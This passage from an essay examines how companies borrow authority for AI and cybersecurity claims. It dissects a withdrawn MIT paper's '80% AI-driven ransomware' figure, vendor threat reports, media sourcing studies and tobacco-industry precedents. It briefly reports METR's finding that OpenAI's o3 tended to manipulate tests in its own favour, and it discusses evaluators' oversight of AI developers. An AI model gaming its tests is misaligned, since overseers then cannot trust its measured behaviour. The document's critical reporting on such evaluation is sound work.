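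All these businesses do better when buyers believe that a risk is large, that someone has measured it and that the product reduces it. A hospital that faces a 2 per cent chance each year of a $10 million attack has an expected loss of $200,000 a year, so software that prevents half of such attacks is worth about $100,000 a year to it. If the vendor convinces the hospital that the chance is 10 per cent, the hospital will value the same software at $500,000 a year. A precise figure helps the vendor because the hospital's security manager has to justify the purchase to a finance director. The hospital must also believe that the attacks can be prevented, or it would have no reason to buy the software.

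Vendors can estimate risks themselves, but buyers know that they have something to sell. A figure from a university is harder to dismiss.

### The 80 per cent figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper dated 10 April 2025, has such a figure in its subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Michael Siegel directs Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (CAMS), a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, and Sander Zeijlemaker is a research affiliate there. Their co-authors, Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, worked for the security company Safe Security, which Baxi co-founded. Safe sells a platform that gives a company a risk score, an estimate of what attacks could cost it and a list of things to fix.

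The central finding is that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83 per cent, "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". A threat actor here is a criminal gang. The 2,272 is the total number of attacks by eight gangs that the authors labelled as AI users. If one member of a gang had used a chatbot to polish one phishing email, every attack by the gang would count as AI-driven under this method.

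The paper's own tables and footnotes are enough to rebuild the figure:

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Source the authors cite beside the gang's name |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 155 | US government advisory |
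| Cactus | 93 | Blog post by the vendor Darktrace about an infection it uncovered |
| DragonForce | 84 | Page by the vendor Halcyon about one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Report by the vendor Check Point on a gang "powered by AI" |
| **Eight gangs counted as AI users** | **2,272** | |
| Play | 340 | Not counted |
| Medusa | 199 | Not counted |
| **All ten gangs** | **2,811** | |

Siegel and colleagues describe the 2,811 attacks as the incidents recorded in 2023 and 2024, but they list exactly that many for these ten gangs in 2024 alone. Over both years, the ten gangs carried out 5,562 attacks. The famous percentage appears to be the share of eight gangs among ten, leaving out attacks by anyone else. They also head the table of ten gangs "AI Associated", and applying that label consistently would have given 100 per cent.

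The four gangs with a US government advisory beside their names account for about three-quarters of the attacks (1,707 of 2,272). The advisories come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and none of those cited mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). The RansomHub advisory, *#StopRansomware* (FBI and CISA, 2024), describes criminals who get in through phishing, known software flaws and password guessing. It advises organisations to install updates, strengthen login checks and train staff. It also dates the gang's start to February 2024, although Siegel and colleagues list 117 RansomHub attacks in 2023, perhaps because they included attacks under the gang's earlier names.

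As in the health minister's case, a government agency's name supports a claim about AI that the agency did not make.

Counting by gang would be unreliable even with better sources. LockBit supplies its software to many unconnected criminals, and CISA and the FBI warn that their methods therefore vary significantly. Even if one of them were proved to have used AI, we would learn very little about the other attacks. FunkSec is the only gang described as already AI-powered in the title of its cited source, and its 74 attacks make up 2.6 per cent of the total.

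### From working paper to sales page

The claim became stronger within the paper itself. A careful sentence about "threat actors utilizing AI" became "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in the executive summary.

A week after the date on the paper, Safe was using it in marketing. *What Is Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Copeland, 2025), a post on Safe's blog, lists what "the researchers recommend". The passage it quotes recommends human oversight, governance frameworks, simulations of AI-driven threats and intelligence sharing. The post's list adds "quantitative cyber risk assessments", which Safe sells. The paper does recommend AI-driven risk quantification elsewhere, with a footnote to an article on Safe's own website about how Safe is transforming the field.

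MIT Sloan then published an article about the research. Its original title was "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, a summary of reporting by The Register. The claim no longer included the gangs or the company.

The trade press repeated the claim. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) told readers of a cybersecurity news site that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". He named Safe as a partner in the study, but his quotations from Siegel also appear in MIT Sloan's article, and he cited nobody who had checked the data. In Goldman's terms, his report added no evidence. The news site Mugglehead credited the university alone in its headline, *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says*. According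 to MIT CAMS's summary of its own conference, the MIT professor Stuart Madnick told the audience that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven.

Safe Security said on its product page, *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity*, that adversarial AI was "responsible for automating over 80% of ransomware operations". This goes far beyond the original claim. A gang can use AI somewhere in its work without having software run its attacks, and the tables don't measure automation. The company credits the finding to research with MIT and ends the page with an invitation to book a demonstration.

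Other vendors could now use the figure too. *The AI Paradox* (2025), an article by the cloud services company Expedient, attributed it to "a recent MIT Sloan analysis".

### The criticism and the withdrawal

In late October 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said it described almost every major ransomware gang as using AI but gave no evidence, and that he monitored many of the gangs and knew the claim was untrue. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, summarised the paper's test as whether attackers "are known to use AI for anything in any capacity", and said the paper never explained how even that was decided.

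Some of this criticism rests on the critics' own authority. Beaumont and Hutchins track criminals for a living, but they can't see whether a gang member has asked a chatbot for help with an email. Readers can check other objections themselves. Hutchins pointed out that several of the gangs had died out before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed. The paper also cites WannaCry as an AI-powered attack. WannaCry spread around the world in 2017, and Hutchins became famous for stopping it.

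MIT Sloan took the paper down at the end of October and replaced it with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. TechRadar had earlier published *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, which repeated the paper's figure without question. The later article included Google's AI search assistant among the sources that contradicted the claim.

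The university's article is still online in a rewritten form (Church, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*). An editor's note explains that MIT Sloan removed references to the working paper. The 80 per cent figure is also gone, but the paper's advice that every organisation needs three kinds of defence remains.

Siegel defended the paper by telling reporters that its main points were that the use of AI in ransomware attacks was increasing, that companies could prepare and that "we should find a way to measure it". The last point is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper, which had already reported a measurement to two decimal places.

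Critics also objected to the authors' connections. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sit on Safe's board and that Safe was funding the collaboration. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* differs slightly, listing Siegel, with his MIT title, and Debayan Gupta, a cryptography professor who was not an author of the paper. An advisory board does not run the company, but the paper's title page gives Siegel's posts at MIT and no role at Safe. If he was already an adviser that April (Safe's list is undated), the page omitted a relevant connection.

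Safe's part in the study was public, since two of the four authors listed the company as their employer. CAMS is also open about being a consortium that companies pay to join. Gooding argues that this arrangement isn't inherently unethical, but that readers tend to mistake MIT's name for a sign of peer review. She has a commercial interest too, since she was writing for Socket, a security company that offers a demonstration on the same page. CAMS kept attracting companies after the withdrawal. MIT CAMS's *Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan Newsletter #62* (2026) welcomed the networking company Cisco as a new member.

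None of these ties is needed to reject the figure, and nothing public shows that the authors doubted it.

### Phishing, deepfakes and frightened executives

In the same paper, Siegel and colleagues write that phishing and deepfake fraud linked to AI "saw a staggering 60% increase" in 2024, but they give no source. Safe Security then told customers on its product page that the working paper "documents a 60% surge".

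The paper does have a footnote for its claim that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by more than 1,000 per cent since 2022. The footnote cites a press release from SlashNext, a company that sells protection against phishing. The release's title reports a 1,265 per cent rise since the launch of ChatGPT, but in all phishing emails, not just AI-generated ones. The paper attributes the whole increase to AI. Criminals may have written many of the extra emails with AI, but they may also have sent more of the old kind, or SlashNext may have become better at catching them. The timing of the rise doesn't show which explanation is right.

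A vendor can also borrow authority from its customers. CrowdStrike, one of the largest security companies, sponsored a survey of 1,100 security leaders, and 38 per cent of them ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The trade magazine CSO Online reported this under a headline that said they were concerned "with good reason", though the article acknowledged that the survey gave an incomplete picture of what ransomware gangs do. Gooding quotes the threat analyst Harlan Carvey, who objects that such surveys measure perception. That perception may come partly from vendors. A security chief who has read that 80 per cent of attacks are AI-driven will naturally rank the threat highly, and her answer is then used as evidence in the next report.

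### What vendors see first

Security companies are often the first to see a new kind of attack, because their software runs on millions of machines and victims call them for help. Professors and officials may have to rely on these companies for data, so it would be foolish to ignore every warning from someone with a product to sell.

In 2025, the security company ESET found what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, in which an AI model composed parts of the attack. One of its researchers thought that criminals were already using it. It was a prototype from New York University, whose researchers estimated that a complete attack used about 70 cents' worth of AI services. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* quotes ESET's reply that its findings remained valid. ESET was right that the software existed but wrong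 about where it came from. If this was the first known case, the 2,272 attacks of 2024 in the MIT paper were AI-driven in some much weaker sense.

Vendors' records also supplied some of the best evidence against the 80 per cent figure. Gooding cites incident data from Mandiant and Sophos, which both sell security services, that point to stolen passwords and weak login checks as the main ways in. Beaumont, who has worked on such incidents, agreed in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. He wrote that any serious response company will name "the classics" as the ways attackers get in. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reported in 2025 that criminals used AI for phishing emails, voice cloning and impersonation, but its findings did not support the claim that AI drove most ransomware attacks.

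An incident record deserves more trust than a slogan from the same company, but a company's published reports may still give a lopsided picture because it chooses which incidents to write about. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) tested this on about a decade of public threat reports. It found that security firms concentrated on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglected attacks on activists, journalists and other civil society groups, which can seldom afford expensive protection. It concluded that the reports worked as advertising as well as intelligence.

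Such a collection can mislead even if every report in it is accurate, just as a hand-picked group of sincere experts can. Suppose 50 banks and 50 human rights groups are attacked, and a vendor writes up 20 of the attacks on banks but only two of the others. A reader who counts the reports will think that banks are ten times as likely to be attacked. The study suggests that vendors will most often describe the AI threats that worry paying customers. For example, a bank's fear of a cloned executive's voice is likely to get more attention than a journalist's fear of voice cloning. But the study covers the years before ChatGPT, so it can't show that vendors now overstate AI threats.

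### Evaluators' names at a product launch

AI developers borrow authority from professional AI testers. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results and often names outside evaluators. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable models, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, each appear in many cards.

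In answer to a safety survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that METR, Apollo and others "add an additional layer of validation for key risks", and gave the system card for its o3 model as an example. METR was less confident in its testing of o3 than the word "validation" suggests. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR was concerned about its limited time with o3 and reported that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. METR added that testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". OpenAI rejected suggestions that it was compromising on safety.

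OpenAI named its testers accurately, and it had reported their work. But a customer who sees METR's name may assume METR approved the model, when METR had run some tests and warned about their limits. In its account of outside testing, OpenAI uses a more modest verb, writing that independent evaluations "supplement" its internal ones. Evaluators can help readers by publishing separately. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, for example, lists Apollo's contributions to system cards, including the one for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and describes what Apollo assessed and found.

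### The agreements of 2026

Evaluators used to see mostly what a developer chose to send them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let a team of outsiders work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic published its prospectus eleven days later, so a respected evaluator's name had some commercial value to the company at the time.

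Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace for METR's six-person team, and METR publishes its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers in his headline that the company would not be able to silence them. That is true in the sense that Anthropic has no veto, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says in its opening sentence.

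Anthropic states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has long said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Operational independence is harder for people who work in Anthropic's offices on its computers. Anthropic also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its name is a little less reassuring than a non-profit's.

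OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if the finding concerns a model about to go on sale.

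The blogger SE Gyges had already attacked the idea when Amodei proposed it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

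The point about authority is the most damaging to Amodei's comparison. A bank supervisor works for the state and can't be dismissed by the bank, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. But Gyges's argument is about whether METR can stop Anthropic from doing something, and an evaluator without that power can still tell the public something the company would have preferred to phrase differently.

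In an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found when it read the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

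This is a small correction, but METR had evidence that the public lacked and was willing to disagree with the company that supplied it. By Goldman's test, its word therefore adds something to Anthropic's. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, METR also lists the confidential material it saw, including five passages missing from the public version, and tries to mark each conclusion that depends on that material, so that readers can see how far they are relying on METR. Readers still can't check the 1.97, because Anthropic has not published the figures behind it.

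## Do coverage and framing change public opinion?

Few people read a system card, a working paper on ransomware or a company's submission to the White House. Most encounter the claims in these documents through the news. Borrowed authority can therefore influence most of the public only if reporters pass it on and readers take notice. Researchers have repeatedly counted whom reporters quote about AI, but they know much less about how the quotations affect readers.

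### How reporters choose their sources

The political scientist Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that American reporters "index" their coverage to the debate among powerful officials. Reporters quote both camps while officials disagree, but give critics outside government much less space once officials agree or stop arguing, however many citizens share the critics' view. Bennett's main example was how *The New York Times* covered US support for rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s. Critics of the policy appeared often while Congress fought President Reagan over it and much less once Congress gave way, although polls still showed most Americans opposed it.

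Bennett was writing about government, but in AI, companies hold much of the power and most of the technical knowledge. If his idea of indexing also applies to companies, it predicts that reporters will readily cover the public quarrel between David Sacks, a White House official, and Dario Amodei, a chief executive, over whether fear of AI is a sales tactic. It also predicts that they will give less space to a researcher who thinks both men overrate the technology, because she has no powerful sponsor.

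A source's title also saves reporters work. No newsroom can establish by its deadline whether AI might kill everyone, but a reporter can quickly confirm that a former Anthropic employee said so. The headline of CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) is accurate as long as Coxon said it. A reporter who checks nothing further is close to Goldman's non-discriminating reflector. A reporter who covers OpenAI every week also depends on continued access to people who work there.

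Alarming stories also attract readers. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls a 2023 post by Steve Rose of *The Guardian*, who said his article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as his article on the best cases. That is only one pair of articles, and the worst-case one had an unusually dramatic headline, about everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. But editors see readership figures like these all the time.

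### Whom reporters quote about AI

In 2018, Brennen and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* adds that the study covered 760 articles and that industry was the largest group of sources, at 33 per cent, with almost twice as many as universities and six times as many as government.

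Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden analysed 1,000 articles in 2023 for the organisation Rootcause. They found that journalists quoted companies far more often than anyone else, according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). None of the 25 most-quoted people and organisations came from civil society, which includes charities and campaign groups. A ranking like this can exaggerate how little civil society is quoted, because if reporters quoted 200 charities twice each, there would be 400 quotations but there might still be no charity in the top 25.

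Barakat's *Selective Perspectives* avoids that problem by giving shares instead of a ranking. It examined a sample of AI articles published in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 per cent worked in the commercial technology industry and 6 per cent in civil society. Birhane and colleagues report this result as the share of quotations, which is a different measure. If an article quotes one executive ten times and nine professors once each, the professors are 90 per cent of the people quoted but account for only 47 per cent of the quotations.

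In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barakat also writes that several of the newspaper's articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". The word "outside" suggests that real expertise is in the companies. Readers might also have taken it to mean that the professor was independent, which is a reason to trust her.

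The paper covered Elon Musk and Sam Altman most often. Musk sued OpenAI during those three months, and proper reporting of a lawsuit requires quoting both sides, so part of the 67 per cent reflects that quarter's events. Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm that aims to challenge the power of technology companies, and Tanner presented the Rootcause findings in The Maybe's *Insight Session*. Both counts therefore come from people who want reporters to call civil society more often. However, anyone can repeat the counts, and the results agree with those of university researchers.

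For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Of these, 155 cited someone from a company and 134 cited an expert or researcher who did not work for one. Politicians and officials appeared in 35 articles, former company employees in 32 and activists in eight.

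Vicsek and colleagues also asked whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers who were describing their own systems, since a professor can be just as attached to an invention as a salesman is. The tone of the articles varied greatly with the answer:

| Whom the article cited | Number of articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
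|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Sources with a stake in a story may make its coverage kinder, but the story's subject also affects both its sources and its tone. An article about a new translation tool will probably quote the developer and sound positive, while one about a wrongful arrest will probably quote a lawyer and sound grim, regardless of how much either source influences the reporter.

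Reporters can also resist their sources. In the *Times*, 38 per cent of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product were still mainly about costs, because the journalists added their own criticism. In the *Journal*, the figure was 7 per cent. Grand claims about a revolution usually took up only a sentence or two and came from people with a stake, so a newspaper could report them without endorsing them.

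Other research suggests that news coverage of AI isn't especially flattering overall. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023, which found their reporting more critical than people had assumed. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which used a language model to classify the tone of news stories, describes a "cautionary bias" in North American coverage.

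The tone of a story doesn't reliably show who benefits from it, though. A story about extinction counts as negative, but Calo and Serazio think such stories help sell AI. These stories used to be rare. Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles and found the threat to humanity in only a few and mass unemployment in five.

### Whom reporters quoted in September 2026

All these counts of sources predate Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so the evidence about that month comes from individual reports. Semafor wrote that "top AI pioneers" had backed the warning. Besides Coxon, it cited Geoffrey Hinton, Paul Christiano and an Anthropic scientist. Christiano, who had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

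Coxon and the people who backed him were all former, current or incoming employees of an AI developer. His backers know the technology well and gave their own judgements rather than just repeating his, so each added some evidence. But they and Coxon belong to a small community whose members read and influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be.

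The White House and critics in the technology industry questioned the motives behind the warnings, according to Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026). This roughly fits indexing, which predicts that disputes between well-placed people set the limits of a story.

The way reporters introduced Coxon mattered too. Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal*, which had broken the story, said in a PBS interview that the warning had such an effect partly because Coxon had worked at two of the top AI companies and "no longer has skin in the game". That was true of Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI.

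The Daily Wire, a conservative opinion site, complained that the *Journal* didn't mention until its tenth paragraph that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. The complaint was fair, because many readers never get that far and four months is a short time to get to know a company. His earlier job at OpenAI did give him more experience than that suggests. The site also undermined its point by asserting, without evidence, that he had "clearly" joined with the idea of quitting.

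Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the technology industry of persuading the press to "hyperventilate". By his account, reporters had told the public that software was poised to kill everybody on the planet. Coxon had claimed that the people building AI believe it *could* do so by the end of the decade. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worries about people repeating the date without the "could". He points out that dangerous capabilities might exist by 2030 without anyone deploying them, and that even if deployed, they would have to defeat every safeguard before they could end humanity. Each step needs its own argument, which is too long for a headline.

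### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Six days after Coxon's post, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) repeated the charge that talk of the apocalypse leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich had already tested whether this happens among ordinary people. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

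Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

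The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
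| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, 69 tests would produce three or four "significant" results by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Reading five headlines led people to rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was weaker when the third study repeated the question on a ten-point scale, and was not statistically significant after the correction. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

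The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which is what the distraction theory predicts. Its corrected p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the conventional threshold, but that alone is a weak reason to dismiss it. A better reason for doubt is that the larger third study didn't reproduce the drop. Calculations from the published figures give a range of plausible effects in the third study from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. The studies also differed in design. Each person in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while everyone in the third rated all of them.

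Hoes said in the University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The experiment did not test Calo's argument, which is about legislatures' time and money.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when a message dealt with nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, than when it dealt with extinction. They work for groups that want the public to demand rules for AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. Their result suggests that extinction is a rather weak theme for raising public concern, though it may affect investors differently.

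### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Hoes and Gilardi gave every headline the same style, which isolated the effect of the message. This suited their question, but their results can't show what a famous name adds. Trippenbach and colleagues also compared messages. Research on AI risk has paid much less attention to who is speaking, although borrowed authority depends on the speaker.

A simple, direct test would show every reader the same warning, attributed at random to a university scientist, a chief executive or a government minister. Half the readers of each version would also learn that the speaker owns shares in an AI company. If the scientist persuaded more people than the executive did, the speaker's identity would be affecting how persuasive the warning was. If learning about the shares removed the scientist's advantage, disclosure would be an effective remedy.

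Experiments on other subjects give some idea of what to expect. In Hovland and Weiss's Yale experiment, the advantage of a trusted name had faded a month later. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. Naming a drug company as the funder lowered the doctors' confidence in rigorous trials as well as poor ones, and did not make them better at telling good evidence from bad.

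Disclosure can also change what the speaker says. In an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated even more when they had to reveal this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers made some allowance for the bias, but not enough. Executives may behave differently from students in an experiment, partly because their public statements face more scrutiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosing someone's shareholding solves the problem.

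### Years of coverage

In their survey experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned which headlines participants read. The groups should therefore be alike in other respects, so a difference between their answers probably comes from the headlines. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinion right after one short reading session, while most people see AI stories irregularly over several years.

The cumulative effect depends heavily on how long each story stays with a reader. Let e be the immediate effect of one batch of stories and r the share of that effect that remains a week later. Someone who reads a similar batch every week, and reacts to each in the same way, will eventually settle at a total effect of:

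e ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose e is 0.25 points, about what the extinction headlines produced on the five-point scale. The total stays at 0.25 if none of the effect remains after a week, reaches 0.5 if half remains, and reaches 2.5 if 90 per cent remains, which would be an enormous change on that scale. The experiments estimate e but not r, the share that remains. Readers may also tire of a message, which would make later batches less effective.

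The control group had also lived through a year of news about ChatGPT and the extinction statement by 2024, so the experiment measured the effect of five more headlines, not the effect of earlier coverage. Outside an experiment, people rarely hear just one side. Anthis and colleagues describe "framing contests", in which professionals, users and journalists promote rival ways of seeing an issue. A message that persuades people on its own may have much less effect when they read a reply to it the same day.

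Polls cover longer periods but are less able to isolate a cause. Fortune (2026) reports that three organisations tracking American opinion, including Gallup, all found that it moved from an even three-way split on data centres to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity prices.

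Coxon's post cannot explain a change in opinion that happened six months earlier. Axios observed that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. News coverage may still have contributed, because people learn about power bills from the news as well as from their own bills. Separating the effect of coverage from that of personal experience would require following the same people for months and recording both what they read and what happened to them.

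### A briefing for reporters in Spain

One response is to offer reporters other people to quote. The Spanish Science Media Centre (SMC Spain), which a public science foundation set up to provide journalists with expert sources, held a briefing on 18 September 2026, ten days after Coxon's post. In its own account, *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), the centre lists the questions it wanted to explore, including whether AI could kill everyone, what evidence supports the warnings and whether financial interests lie behind calls to slow down. Much of the September coverage had not separated these questions.

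All three speakers came from research institutes. Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded one of Spain's main AI institutes, thought the warnings involved marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. He argued that describing AI models in human terms makes them look more advanced to investors and customers. Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela said nothing supported the claim that we are on the brink of an existential risk, but that cybersecurity and the lack of rules were good reasons to worry. Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, thought the tools were already dangerous, partly because they can behave in harmful ways that nobody foresaw.

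Reporters who attended could quote three named specialists who disagreed with the best-known people in the story and had also thought about present dangers. But the organisers did not include anyone like Hinton or Evan Hubinger to defend the estimates of extinction risk, so a reporter who relied on the briefing alone would have had a different one-sided set of sources.

The speakers had their own interest, since they lead or founded institutes that benefit from research funding. Barro told the reporters that governments had neglected public investment and that academic research was out of step with the most advanced AI. He also complained about the companies' secrecy. He may well be right. If so, an independent professor may not have seen the evidence that a company with a commercial stake has.

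## How good is the comparison with tobacco and oil?

Tobacco companies also knew things about their products that independent scientists could not see. Critics often compare AI companies to them, and sometimes to oil companies, to suggest that the same thing is happening again. But tobacco companies used other people's authority in several ways, and AI companies resemble them more in some of these than in others.

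### The Plaza Hotel and Project Whitecoat

In December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for their industry's existence, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. They formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, ran it, according to a page about the committee on TobaccoTactics, a University of Bath website that monitors the industry.

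The firm's founder, John Hill, had given up smoking for his health about ten years earlier. He had little faith in advertising. As the historian Allan Brandt explains in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill understood that everyone knew advertisements served the advertiser, while people thought of science as disinterested. His staff considered attacking researchers personally or assuring the public that cigarettes were safe, but rejected both as shortsighted. Instead, they looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer.

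*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes what followed. In 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. By 1986, the committee, by then renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, could boast of spending over $130 million on independent research and producing nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The council did fund research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

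Much of this research was good, which made it more useful to the companies. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. The industry could use those institutions' names without anyone at them having to say cigarettes were safe.

The method was already in use before 1953. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that sugar companies had set up a research foundation ten years earlier, and that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director.

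In the late 1980s, Philip Morris's Project Whitecoat covertly sought European scientists who had no previous connection with tobacco companies and might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Opponents would find these scientists harder to discount than known allies of the industry.

*British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes how the company secretly wrote reports that appeared under the names of an advertising association and a professor, J. J. Boddewyn. The association's reports of 1983 and 1986 did not mention his ties to the industry. In a 1989 journal article, he admitted, "I am biased", because tobacco companies had paid him as an expert witness. This case is even plainer than that of the misquoted health minister, because British American Tobacco wrote the text itself, while the company that misquoted her started with words she had said.

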